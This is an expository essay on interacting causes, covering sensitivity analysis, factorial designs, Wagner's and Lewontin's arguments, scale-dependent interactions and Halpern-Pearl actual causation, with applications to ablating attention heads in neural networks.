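The failure here comes more from moving one variable at a time than from measuring one at a time. An engineer can find, by making tiny separate changes at (0, 0), that f rises at a rate of 2 with each variable, and then raise both together to go straight up the ridge. Steepest ascent works this way. But a change of 0.01 in x raises f by only about 0.02, so even a little noise would hide the increase.

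The interaction also depends on how the engineer defines the variables. If the controls set the sum s = x + y and the difference d = x − y, the formula becomes −10d² − 0.1(s − 10)², which is additive, so adjusting one control and then the other would find the peak. Yates made a similar point about measurement when he wrote that the statistician provisionally imposes the additive law on the data, which do not contain it.

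### How much of the space the points cover

People who build computer models of climates or economies face the same choice in a *sensitivity analysis*, which works out how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. Most move one input at a time away from its most likely value. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) offers a geometric proof that this is inefficient.

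Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to show how much changing one input at a time can miss. The possible combinations of three inputs form a cube, here with sides of length 1. Moving one input by a half from the centre leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner. All the points reached this way lie on or inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which fills π/6 of it, or about 52 per cent. In ten dimensions the share is π⁵/(120 × 2¹⁰), or about 0.25 per cent. They conclude that changing ten inputs one at a time leaves more than 99.75 per cent of the space unexplored. The sphere overstates what is explored, because the points lie only along the ten axes. Saltelli (2016) called this "total blindness" about how the model behaves when its inputs move freely.

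In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a corner is about 1.58 from the centre, more than three times as far as any point reached by changing one input at a time from the centre. Most of the space consists of combinations in which many inputs are unusual at once, and a one-at-a-time plan includes none of them.

But the percentage doesn't measure how little the modeller knows. A plan that moves each of ten inputs up and down, one at a time, has 21 points, and any 21 points have zero volume wherever they are placed. Splitting each input's range in half divides the space into 1,024 boxes, so a random sample of 300 points would also leave most of the boxes empty. How much the empty space matters depends on the model. If the response is additive, a modeller who measures the effect of moving each input from the centre can calculate the output at every corner without running the model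 there. Saltelli and colleagues make an exception only for models proved to be linear, but the exception should cover every additive model, including nonlinear ones.

A one-at-a-time plan cannot show whether a model is additive, because no point in the plan changes more than one input from the baseline. Modellers who rely on such a plan are assuming additivity, often without realising it.

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited sensitivity analyses and found that many didn't explore the space of inputs properly. They say modellers keep changing one input at a time partly because Mill's method makes the results easy to interpret. Modellers also trust their starting values and want to stay near them, which seems reasonable if the real system stays near them too. Finally, moving more inputs makes the model more likely to crash, but Saltelli and colleagues consider this an advantage because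 crashes expose errors in the program.

### Single, pairwise and higher-order terms

Two on/off variables have only one interaction between them, but three have four. Write y101 for the outcome with the first and third on and the second off, and so on. Then

y111 − y000 = a1 + a2 + a3 + a12 + a13 + a23 + a123,

where, for example,

a1 = y100 − y000,

a12 = y110 − y100 − y010 + y000,

a123 = y111 − y110 − y101 − y011 + y100 + y010 + y001 − y000.

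The rule behind these formulas works for any number of variables. The term for a group is the effect of changing the whole group minus the terms for every smaller group inside it. This leaves the part of the effect that the smaller groups don't account for.

If a safe needs three keys and we start with none, every single and pairwise term is zero and the three-way term is 1. For the three heads, where any two are enough, we start with all of them disabled. The single terms are then zero and each pairwise term is 1. The pairwise terms add up to 3, which overstates the joint effect because the third head adds nothing once two are working, so the three-way term is −2 and the total is 1.

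The expansion is exact for every system, additive or not, because it includes a term for every combination of variables. This also means that it saves no work by itself. Three variables give seven terms, ten give 1,023, and finding them all requires running every combination. An experimenter saves effort only if most of the higher-order terms are small enough to ignore, as the principle of effect hierarchy suggests. Experiments are needed to find out whether that is true of neural networks and how much work it takes to test their components jointly.

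The terms above are measured from one starting point, with everything off. Factorial designs instead average each variable's effect over the settings of the other variables. With two variables, these averages sum to the full joint effect. For the tomato plants whose treatments interact, the averages are 4.5 kg for fertiliser and 3.5 kg for water, which sum to 8 kg. Each of the two pumps has an average effect of one half, as does each of the two keys. Averaging avoids giving the pumps no credit and the keys double credit, but it gives identical results for redundancy and joint necessity, so only the sign of the interaction distinguishes them.

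With more variables the averages may no longer sum to the joint effect. Each key of a three-key safe makes a difference in one setting out of four, so its average effect is a quarter and the three together account for only three-quarters. (Shapley values, which weight the settings differently, always add up to the whole.)

Averaging can also hide a response completely. Suppose three switches control one lamp, which is on when an odd number of switches are on (three-way exclusive-or). Turning on the first switch turns the lamp on in two of the four settings of the other switches and off in the other two, so its average effect is zero. The interaction between the first two switches is −2 when the third is off and +2 when it is on, which also averages to zero, and the same is true of every other pair. The whole response is therefore in the three-way term, and knowing the positions of only two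 switches doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on.

The same expansion can be written in terms of variance. Ratto and Saltelli, in *An Efficient Approach to Deal with the Curse of Dimensionality*, divide the variance of a model's output into parts due to each input alone and to several inputs acting together. An input's own part is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if that input were fixed. If every combination of switches is equally likely, each switch's own share is zero, and so is the share of every pair. A modeller who computed only those shares would find all of the variance unexplained, and so would at least know that something was missing.

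### Fractional designs and their price

Each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of runs in a full factorial design. A *fractional* design uses only a carefully chosen subset of those runs, but this makes some effects indistinguishable from others, which statisticians call *aliasing*.

The pea trial shows how this happens. Suppose an experimenter had run only the four combinations with an odd number of fertilisers, which are nitrogen alone, slag alone, potash alone and all three together. The average yield would have been 3.5 pounds lower with slag than without it. In the other four combinations (no fertiliser and each of the three pairs), the average would have been 1.2 pounds higher with slag. Across all eight combinations in the full trial, slag lowered the average yield by 1.2 pounds.

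In the odd half, the plots with slag are those where nitrogen and potash are both present or both absent. Comparing slag with no slag is therefore the same comparison as the one that measures the interaction between nitrogen and potash. The experimenter gets slag's main effect plus half that interaction, or −1.2 − 2.35 = −3.55. The even half gives the main effect minus half the interaction, or −1.2 + 2.35 = 1.15. Both estimates are well within the noise of this small trial, but they would differ even without noise because the interaction enters them with opposite signs. To separate the two effects, the experimenter has to run the other half as well, since more plots of the same four combinations would only reduce the noise.

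Yates ran both halves but put them in separate blocks of land. Differences in fertility between blocks then didn't affect his estimates of the main effects or the pairwise interactions, but he could no longer distinguish the three-way interaction from a difference in soil. He thought this trade-off was worthwhile because high-order interactions in field trials are usually negligible. Larger designs can offer a better trade-off. With five variables, a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations mixes each main effect only with a four-way interaction, and each pairwise interaction only with a three-way one.

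An experimenter who assumes there are no interactions can go much further. Yates considers weighing seven light objects on a scale that needs a zero correction. The obvious plan is to weigh each object once and take one reading with the scale empty. Yates instead takes eight readings with different groups of objects, so that each object is on the scale for four readings and off it for four, and every other object is present in half of each set. Subtracting the average of the four readings without an object from the average of the four with it gives its weight, with a quarter of the variance of the obvious plan. Because weights add, there are no interactions to detect here, and the only advantage of changing several things at once is precision.

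If the assumption is wrong, an error caused by some objects can distort the estimate for another. With the objects labelled a to g, this plan puts d on the scale exactly when a and b are both on it or both off it. If the scale reads 1 gram too high whenever a and b are on it together, the estimate for d will be half a gram too high. The orthogonal arrays that Frey and colleagues tested can have the same weakness, which probably helps to explain why they did so badly on the outcomes with strong interactions.

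The lamp with three switches is the extreme case. The lamp is on in the four combinations with an odd number of switches on, and off in the other four. An experimenter who ran only one of these halves would see the same outcome four times and conclude that none of the switches works. Starting with everything off and turning on one switch at a time also takes four runs, but shows that all three work.

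## The view that interacting causes cannot be separated

Testing every combination of variables measures every interaction, but it doesn't show how to divide an outcome among causes that interact. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that there is usually no correct way to divide such an outcome. The biologist Andreas Wagner later went further and doubted that single variables in most nonlinear systems count as causes in any useful sense.

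### Wagner's argument

Wagner (1999), in *Causality in Complex Systems*, starts from the equations mathematical biologists use to describe change. The state of a system is a list of numbers x1, …, xn, each of which might represent the concentration of a chemical or the activity of a neuron. The equations give each variable's rate of change, or its next value, from the current values of all the variables. Wagner counts a change in one variable as a cause. Its effect may be local, a difference in the rates or next values, or global, a difference in where the system ends up.

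Scientists look for *regular* causes, which have the same effect each time, because only these support prediction. A claim about a regular cause includes the condition "everything else being equal". Changing the whole state at once would leave nothing to hold equal, so Wagner considers only changes to one variable or a few out of many.

In practice scientists can't hold everything else equal, because they don't control all the other variables and may not know what they are. A geneticist who disables one gene often has little control over the rest of the genome. The result is still useful if the rest of the genome doesn't affect it. Wagner therefore adds a stronger condition, separability. One variable is *separable* from another if the effect of changing it does not depend on the other's value.

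Linear systems meet this condition. If each rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables, raising x1 by 2 changes a rate by twice x1's weight, whatever the values of the other variables. Long-run effects can still depend on the other variables, but a change of coordinates removes that dependence. Wagner saw no comparable guarantee for nonlinear systems and concluded that regular causes make sense only where a system is linear or behaves like one.

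One of Wagner's biological examples is a reactor in which several kinds of RNA molecule copy themselves and compete. If xi is the share of kind i and λi measures how fast it replicates, then

dxi/dt = xi(λi xi − Σ λj xj²).

The sum is the same for every kind, so the logarithm of the ratio x1/x2 grows at the rate λ1x1 − λ2x2. The kind with the largest λx therefore grows relative to the others until it takes over. Suppose three kinds replicate equally fast, so the most common one takes over, and an experimenter adds 10 units of kind 2 to three different mixtures.

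| Units of kinds 1, 2 and 3 | Winner if left alone | Winner after adding 10 units of kind 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | Kind 1 | Kind 1 |
| 40, 35, 25 | Kind 1 | Kind 2 |
| 40, 35, 50 | Kind 3 | Kind 3 |

The same addition changes the winner in only one mixture, and predicting which one requires knowing the amounts of all three kinds.

Wagner worried that insurers and employers might act on claims that a gene causes a disease. People with the same sickle-cell genotype can be ill to quite different degrees, partly because they differ in at least two other places in the genome. One study linked schizophrenia to markers on chromosome 5, but the link did not reappear in a different pedigree. These cases don't support the argument equally well. The sickle-cell mutation causes the disease, even though the severity varies. The schizophrenia result may have failed to replicate because the second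 pedigree had a different genetic background, or because the original link was a chance finding.

### Separable but not linear

Wagner's condition doesn't require linearity, since a nonlinear response can still be additive. For example, if the next value of x1 is x1² + x2, then x1 is separable from x2 over a single step.

Over two steps, Wagner's argument regains much of its force. If x2 stays fixed, applying the law twice gives

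(x1² + x2)² + x2 = x1⁴ + 2x1²x2 + x2² + x2,

and the term 2x1²x2 is an interaction. Raising x1 from 1 to 2 adds 15 if x2 is 0 and 21 if x2 is 1, but subtracts 15 if x2 is −5. Repeating a linear law only produces another linear law, so this can't happen in a linear system. It can easily happen across the nonlinear layers of a transformer.

Another of Wagner's examples counts against his conclusion. It is an oscillator with two variables, whose behaviour depends on r, the distance of the point (x1, x2) from the origin. If r starts below 1, the oscillation dies out. If r starts above 1, the system settles into a circle of radius 2. Lowering x1 from 1.2 to 0.7 stops the oscillation if x2 is 0, because r falls from 1.2 to 0.7. If x2 is 0.8, r falls only from 1.44 to 1.06 and the oscillation continues. So x1 is not separable from x2. But if we describe the same system by the distance r and the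 angle θ, Wagner's equations become

dr/dt = r(1 − r)(r − 2) and dθ/dt = 1.

The angle advances at a constant rate, and the effect of changing the distance doesn't depend on the angle. The system is still nonlinear, but its two variables are now fully separable. Wagner allowed a change of coordinates for linear systems, and this nonlinear system needs a different kind. In practice, an experimenter has to find such variables and be able to change them, and many systems may not have any.

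Wagner also discusses a network of simple neurons, each with a value of +1 or −1. A neuron's next value is the sign of a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. If the neurons form a ring and each responds only to its two neighbours, the effect of one neighbour depends only on the other. Wagner points out that if every neuron connects to every other, the effect of changing one may depend on all the rest. But the rest affect a given neuron only through their weighted total, so an experimenter who knows that total can predict the effect without knowing each value.

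### Bricks and mortar

Lewontin makes a narrower argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each one's contribution by counting the bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he writes, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and bricks. Likewise, a man's height cannot be divided into inches from his genes and inches from his environment.

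Biologists usually avoid this problem by asking about differences between individuals. An *analysis of variance* divides the variation in a population into parts associated with genes, with environment, and with the interaction between them. Lewontin objected that the result describes only the population studied. To predict what an intervention would do, a biologist needs each genotype's *norm of reaction*, a record of the trait that genotype produces in each environment.

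Suppose two breeds of plant reach these heights at three temperatures.

| Breed | Cool | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 18 |

If both breeds and all three temperatures are equally common, the breeds have the same average height, and temperature accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in height, the interaction for 20 per cent, and breed for none. If every plant grows at the cool temperature, breed accounts for all of the variance, even though each breed responds to temperature exactly as before.

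Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. Suppose nine-tenths of the plants grow at the mild temperature and the rest are split equally between cool and hot. The variance in height is then 2. Moving every plant to the hot temperature eliminates variation in temperature but raises the variance in height to 4, because the breeds differ more there.

Lewontin found few measured norms of reaction to draw on. In an experiment with fruit flies, Dobzhansky and Spassky recorded how well larvae of different genotypes survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes survived poorly at every temperature, but for most, survival varied with temperature, and many of the norms of reaction crossed. The experiment shows that crossing can be common, but it covered only one trait in one species.

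If the lines are parallel, effects are additive and the analysis of variance does describe how the causes work. Lewontin thought biologists assumed this far too readily, and called the expectation that main effects will explain most of what we see "a pure a priori prejudice". He also warned that a small interaction in one population doesn't justify the assumption, because the interaction could be large over a wider range of environments. The same caution applies to the engineering experiments that Frey and colleagues analysed, where main effects usually dominated over the ranges of values the engineers chose to test.

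The philosopher Neven Sesardic disputes Lewontin's criticism. In *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, Oftedal (2005) suggests that the two disagree partly because they have different concepts of genetic causation.

### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Some interactions exist on one scale of measurement but not on another, as with the two drugs against infection. The tomato plants' treatments have an interaction of 3 kg, but fertiliser multiplies the yield by 2.5 whether the plants are dry (from 2 kg to 5 kg) or watered (from 4 kg to 10 kg). Logarithms turn products into sums, so the interaction is zero on a logarithmic scale.

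In *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call such interactions *removable*. They discuss a study of smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. Compared with people who neither currently smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, smokers without exposure had 21.7 times the risk of lung cancer, exposed people who didn't smoke had 10.2 times the risk, and exposed smokers had 43.1 times the risk. If the relative risks multiplied, the last figure would be about 221. If the increases over the baseline risk added, it would be 30.9. The data rule out multiplication, but chance could explain the difference between 43.1 and 30.9. Whether smoking and asbestos interact therefore depends on the scale. The researchers wanted to know whether exposed workers needed special help to stop smoking. The additive scale suits that question because it compares how many extra cancers smoking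 causes in exposed and unexposed people.

A rescaling that keeps outcomes in the same order can't remove a reversal. In another of their examples, women of normal weight who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of those who had not, while among obese women, users had 0.67 times the risk of non-users. On every such scale, the therapy is associated with higher risk in the first group and lower risk in the second.

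Exact redundancy also remains under any rescaling that preserves order, because equal outcomes stay equal and unequal ones stay unequal. Stopping one of two redundant pumps still has no effect while the other is running and some effect when the other is off. Joint necessity remains for the same reason.

Changing the outcome scale can remove the interaction between two nearly redundant causes. Suppose either pump alone fills a tank to 99 cm and both together fill it to 100 cm. If we score the empty tank as 0, 99 cm as 1 and 100 cm as 2, the pumps' effects become additive, but the last centimetre counts as much as the first 99. If each of two on/off causes always changes the outcome, and does so in the same direction whether the other is on or off, some order-preserving scale will remove their interaction. The existence of such a scale therefore means little. Berrington de González and Cox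 warn against using a scale that is hard to interpret just to make effects additive.

Geneticists must choose a rule for deciding whether two mutations interact. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* compares two such rules in yeast. Suppose one mutant grows at 0.8 of the normal rate and another at 0.5. Multiplying these rates predicts 0.4 for a yeast with both mutations, while subtracting both losses from 1 predicts 0.3. If the double mutant grows at 0.4, the mutations interact only under the additive rule. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* recommends choosing the rule so that most mutations count as non-interacting. This is a reasonable way to find unusual pairs, but it makes interactions rare partly by definition.

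The choice of scale probably doesn't explain all reported interactions. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, reanalysed seven data sets in which earlier studies had reported interactions among several mutations. Five of them had nonlinear scales, but after correcting for this, Sailer and Harms still found statistically significant interactions among several mutations in all seven. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that most protein studies have nevertheless overestimated such interactions. Some didn't properly account for a nonlinear scale, and others measured every effect relative to one reference sequence, which let small errors produce many apparent interactions.

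*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* replies that a single nonlinear transformation can always represent specific interactions, and specific interactions can always represent such a transformation, so the question is which description is more meaningful. The claim about transformations holds only if the transformation can change the order of outcomes. For example, the state of the staircase lamp depends only on a sum, the number of switches that are on, but the lamp goes from off to on and back to off as that number increases.

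### Removing one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers understand. They simulated the processor of an early Atari game console while it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They forced each of its 3,510 transistors in turn to stay on, and recorded which games still drew their first frame.

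| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511.)

The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of addition, and are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors", as someone who didn't know how the chip worked might. They doubted that the results would apply to other games, and concluded that the experiment brought them little closer to understanding the processor. They thought the experiment would have been far more informative if they could also have controlled exactly what code the chip was running.

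Jonas and Kording's experiment doesn't show that interacting causes can't be separated. If a game fails when one transistor is stuck on, that change did stop the game. The error is to infer the transistor's function from the list of games that fail, and testing pairs of transistors wouldn't correct it. Redundancy may be a problem for the 1,565 transistors that had no effect, since some may have had substitutes, though others may not have mattered during start-up. To check every pair among all 3,510 transistors, the researchers would have had to test about 6.2 million altered chips on each game.

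### Effects without shares

Lewontin accepted that genes and environment are both causes, and in each of his diagrams both affect the trait. But he denied that one individual's trait can be divided into a part due to each. If the person mixing the mortar stops work, the wall doesn't get built, even though nobody can say what percentage of it that person built.

The philosopher Elliott Sober contrasted a corn plant with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. The two forces add, so a physicist can say how much of the acceleration each one causes, but a biologist can't do the same for the plant's genes and environment. According to Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Sober concluded that different sciences have different ways of apportioning causal responsibility. Northcott disagrees and proposes one formula for both cases:

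E(C1 and W) − E(C0 and W).

This is the outcome E with the actual cause C1 minus the outcome with a chosen alternative C0, with the same background conditions W in both cases.

*Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott, 2008) argues that it makes sense to assign responsibility for an individual plant's height, but that no single way of doing so is correct. Northcott applies the formula to an imaginary corn plant 145 cm tall. Without genes the plant would have no height, so its genes make a difference of 145 cm. The same is true of its environment, and of both together. But the plant's fertiliser made a difference of 45 cm compared with the average result of two other fertilisers, while its strain made a difference of only 7.5 cm compared with two other strains. Whether genes or environment matter more therefore depends on the alternatives used for comparison.

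This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that causes of a single outcome can't be compared at all. It is less effective against Lewontin, because Northcott's imaginary strains and fertilisers don't interact, and Lewontin had already made an exception for additive cases. For the tomato plant from earlier that yields 10 kg, removing the fertiliser would lower the yield by 6 kg and removing the extra water would lower it by 5 kg, but removing both would lower it by only 8 kg. The first two figures are correct effects, but they can't be shares of the 8 kg because they add up to 11 kg.

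Northcott's formula also helps with redundant causes. In an example of Sober's, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with neither man firing, but none compared with Watson firing instead. Sober accepts that Holmes's shot was a cause even though it made no difference, while Northcott says that the two answers compare the shot with different alternatives.

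Wagner's broader conclusion is harder to defend. Casini (2012), in *Causality in Complex Systems*, replies that scientists who study complex systems routinely make causal claims, such as that the introduction of perch drove cichlid fish to extinction. Casini also draws on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that scientific laws hold only in certain domains but can explain what happens there. Scientists could be wrong to make such causal claims, but Wagner himself allowed that regular causes may be meaningful within small regions of a nonlinear system.

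Even the RNA example contains a regularity of this kind. Whenever kind 2 trails the leader by less than 10 units, adding 10 units of it makes it win. We can use this rule to predict outcomes, although it doesn't apply to every mixture. Other philosophers, notably James Woodward, require only that some intervention on a variable change the outcome in some setting.

Wagner's contrast between regular and singular causes also fits neural networks poorly. His example of a singular cause is the invention of the steam engine, which nobody can repeat. Researchers can repeat an intervention on a network exactly, so its effect in a given state is regular even if every component interacts with every other. They have to repeat the intervention in other states to find out how widely the effect holds.

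## The view that causal relevance is relative to a setting

Woodward makes the setting part of his definition of a cause. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, X is a *direct cause* of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while other interventions hold every other variable in the system at some value. The effect may differ or be absent at other values, so a variable can be a cause without being separable from the rest in Wagner's sense.

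### One setting is enough

The definition requires only that some change in X alters Y in some setting of the other variables, so a researcher who finds one such change in one setting has shown that X is a direct cause. Showing that X is not a direct cause is much harder. Even if attention heads could only be switched on or off, proving that one head in GPT-2 small is irrelevant would mean testing it against every combination of the other 143, about 10^43 settings.

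Holding other variables fixed can also reveal an effect that an ordinary experiment would miss. Suppose raising X by 1 directly raises Y by 2, but also raises Z by 1, and each unit of Z lowers Y by 2. The two effects cancel, so changing X alone never changes Y. But if Z is held fixed, raising X by 1 raises Y by 2. The encyclopedia therefore distinguishes direct causes from *total causes*, which change the outcome when the rest of the system is free to respond. Here X is a direct cause of Y but not a total one. Someone deciding whether to change X needs to know its total effect, but that effect doesn't show the two separate routes, which are needed to explain how the system works.

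### The objection that almost everything is relevant

If making a difference in one setting is enough to count as a cause, the list of causes may become absurdly long. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) describes an election in which candidate A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none. If eight of A's voters had chosen C instead, A would have beaten C by 9 votes to 8, and a switch from B to C by one voter would have produced a tie. Because a vote for B makes a difference to A's victory in that hypothetical setting, a sufficiently permissive definition counts votes for B as causes of A's actual victory.

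Nearly every neuron in a large neural network feeds into the output by some route, and there is probably some setting of the other neurons in which changing it would alter the answer. If so, we learn almost nothing about a neuron by calling it causally relevant.

One reply is that causes differ in how widely their effects hold. Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* gives the example of a mousetrap. A stronger spring makes the hammer strike harder, but only until the spring is too strong for the catch or the bar that holds the hammer back. Woodward and the philosopher Sandra Mitchell both think that this kind of stability comes in degrees and that scientists should stop dividing generalisations into strict laws and mere accidents. *The Epistemology of Causal Selection* argues that *portable* causes, whose effects carry over to other circumstances, matter more because they help people predict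 and intervene. On this view, a vote for B is relevant but unimportant, since it makes a difference only after eight other people have changed their minds.

Limiting the settings before asking the question also helps. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, points out that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question. It might be about people in general, or about why only some people fall ill when the virus is present. In the second case the virus can't be the answer, because it is present both in those who fall ill and in those who don't. Mackie calls the range of cases under comparison the *causal field*. Patching between two prompts that differ only in the landmark they name limits the field in much the same way.

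These replies are sound, but they make "relevant" only a small part of a useful causal claim. The researcher also has to say how widely the effect holds, which an experiment in one setting can't show. Even then, how widely an effect holds doesn't determine how important it is. A smoke alarm makes no difference to a household on almost all days, but people still want to know what it does.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

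Philosophers distinguish whether X can affect Y from whether it did so on a particular occasion, and call the second a question of *actual causation*. The forum post *When Observation Beats Experiment* describes hypothetical rats that turn purple when they have enough of a pigment, which their bodies make from either of two chemicals. Experiments can show that raising either chemical turns a rat purple, but finding out which one made these particular rats purple requires measuring the chemicals in them.

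Lawyers often settle such questions with the *but-for test*, under which something is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test works well for the safe with two keys, but it fails in two kinds of case. In *overdetermination*, several causes are at work and each is sufficient, as when two arsonists each start a fire that would burn down the whole forest. Neither fire passes the test, because the forest would have burned without it. In *preemption*, one cause produces the outcome and another would have produced it otherwise. Suppose two fires are approaching a house and the first burns it down before the second arrives. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, note that many juries would call the first fire the actual cause, but it fails the test because the second would have burned the house anyway.

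Mackie's alternative starts with a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned stove could also have started a fire. Nor was it sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. But these conditions together were sufficient, and without the short circuit the others would not have been. Mackie calls such a factor an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if

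(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the example, A is the short circuit, X is the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, and Y covers every other way the fire could have started.

This definition correctly handles the case of three heads, any two of which are enough to produce the right answer. For the first head, X is "at least one of the other two works" and Y is "both of the others work". Each head is therefore an INUS condition of the right answer, even though removing it alone from the intact model does not change the answer.

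For A to have caused P on a given occasion, Mackie also requires that A and X were present and that, as a rule, no other sufficient condition was. The two arsonists fail this last requirement, so neither fire counts as a cause. Mackie makes an exception for a factor that belongs to every sufficient condition present. When a cricket team's wicket-keeper is injured, he can't bat and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so neither passes the but-for test. The injury does pass, because without it neither misfortune would have happened. An attention head that feeds two redundant later heads would also pass, since ablating it would disable both.

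In cases of preemption, what counts as the cause depends on how one describes the other condition. If that condition is "the second fire burns the house", it was absent, and the first fire counts as the cause. If it is "the second fire is on its way and nothing will stop it", it was present and sufficient for the house to burn, so the first fire doesn't count.

### Holding the backup at its actual value

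Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but allow it to be applied in settings other than the actual one. The cause and the outcome must both have occurred, and there must be some setting of the variables outside the causal path in which changing the cause changes the outcome. If the second arsonist had never lit a match, the forest would have burned only if the first one had. The first arsonist's match is therefore a cause of the fire, and so is the second's by the same argument.

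Halpern and Pearl add a condition to avoid counting too many things as causes. In the earlier example, pump 1 fills a tank while pump 2 is on standby. If we imagine pump 1 off, the tank fills only because pump 2 was on standby, so the standby seems to be a cause even though pump 2 never ran. They require that, in the imagined setting, the outcome still occurs when the supposed cause is present and any variables along its path take their actual values. Pump 2 was actually not running, and with both pumps off the tank is empty, so the standby fails this condition.

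According to Halpern, the first version of the definition, from 2001, was still too permissive. In one counterexample, A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The definition counted A's loading as a cause of the death, because it allowed causation to be tested in a setting where B fires and C doesn't. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005, and further counterexamples followed. In Halpern's *modified definition* of 2015, the test may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had.

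Under this simpler rule, pump 1 is a cause. If an engineer keeps pump 2 off, as it actually is, and then stops pump 1, the tank empties. Taking pump 2 off standby makes no difference while pump 1 runs, whatever else the engineer holds fixed, so pump 2 being on standby is not a cause.

The encyclopedia describes a similar procedure for two genes, where the second becomes active only if the first fails. The geneticist holds the second gene inactive and varies the first, then disables the first and varies the second. The first experiment shows what the first gene normally does, and the second shows that the second gene can replace it. Researchers can do the same in a neural network by saving every component's output from an ordinary run, then ablating one head while holding its suspected backups at their saved outputs.

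This procedure doesn't work for the two arsonists. The second match was actually lit, and if we hold it lit, the forest burns whether or not the first arsonist lights a match. Under the modified definition, the two matches are a cause only together, and each is part of that cause.

| Case | But-for test | Original definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires, either enough | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause | Only the pair is a cause |
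| Two fires, both needed | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Pump 1 running, pump 2 on standby | Neither is a cause | Pump 1 is a cause | Pump 1 is a cause |

Halpern considers it arguably an advantage that the modified definition gives different answers for the first two cases. The difference between the first and third cases matters more to an experimenter. An experimenter can detect a component whose backup was idle by freezing the rest of the system, but has to remove two redundant components together if both are working.

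All these verdicts depend on which variables the model includes. If the model of the pumps recorded only whether each was available, it would have the same form as the model of the arsonists, and we couldn't use it to single out pump 1. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) shows that extra variables can separate stories that otherwise look identical. Halpern and Pearl welcome this dependence because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model is better. The same dependence means that two researchers could reach different verdicts about the same network if one treats whole layers as components and the other treats single heads as components.

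Philosophers haven't settled on one definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and it compares twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's modified version. An experimenter can mostly ignore this dispute, because people who accept the same model agree on what would happen under every joint intervention and disagree only about which of those facts make something a cause.

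### Whether one mechanism can change alone

These tests assume that an experimenter can override one mechanism without altering the others, which Woodward calls *modularity*. Boone gives the example of pulling back the mousetrap's hammer by hand. This overrides the usual link between the catch and the hammer's starting position, but the spring still acts on the hammer as before. If moving the hammer also changed how the spring worked, nobody could tell the two effects apart.

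Mitchell argues that many biological systems are not modular. When geneticists disable a gene in a mouse, they often see little or no change in the animal. Mitchell says this happens in up to 30 per cent of cases, while Boone cites other estimates of 10 to 15 per cent. If a spare copy of the gene is the reason, the geneticist can disable that too. But if nothing changes even then, Mitchell argues, the remaining genes may have begun to affect one another in new ways. Boone compares this to a petrol engine that turns itself into a diesel when a spark plug fails. The intervention would then have changed several mechanisms, and its result would be weak evidence of how the intact system worked. Mitchell concludes that biologists need new methods and new concepts of causation.

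Boone replies that some of these null results are probably cases where nobody has found the effect yet. The German Mouse Clinic examined more than 80 lines of mice with disabled genes and found previously unknown effects in 95 per cent of them. Mice without one receptor seemed normal in a long series of tests, until researchers made them swim and noticed that their coats stayed wet longer.

Boone's other reply is that many systems recover through feedback, which takes time. A spider that loses a leg walks badly at first, then improves as it adjusts how it moves its other legs. An experimenter who watches it right after the loss can see what the leg contributed. The later adjustments are effects of losing the leg, so they don't violate modularity.

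This is convincing for spiders but less so for the mice. A mouse bred without a gene develops without it from the start, so there is no moment just after the loss to observe. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward accepts that the usual kind of mechanistic explanation may not suit many biological systems. But Matthiessen found, in *Causal Concepts Guiding Model Specification in Systems Biology*, that scientists who model gene networks still rely on an interventionist idea of cause in practice.

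Neural networks satisfy the assumption much better than mice do. When a researcher ablates a head during a run, the program overrides that head's output but leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. A later head may behave quite differently, but only because its input has changed. The backup behaviour measured in language models is therefore a kind of preemption, not a failure of modularity. This reasoning doesn't apply if the model is retrained after the ablation, because retraining changes the weights.

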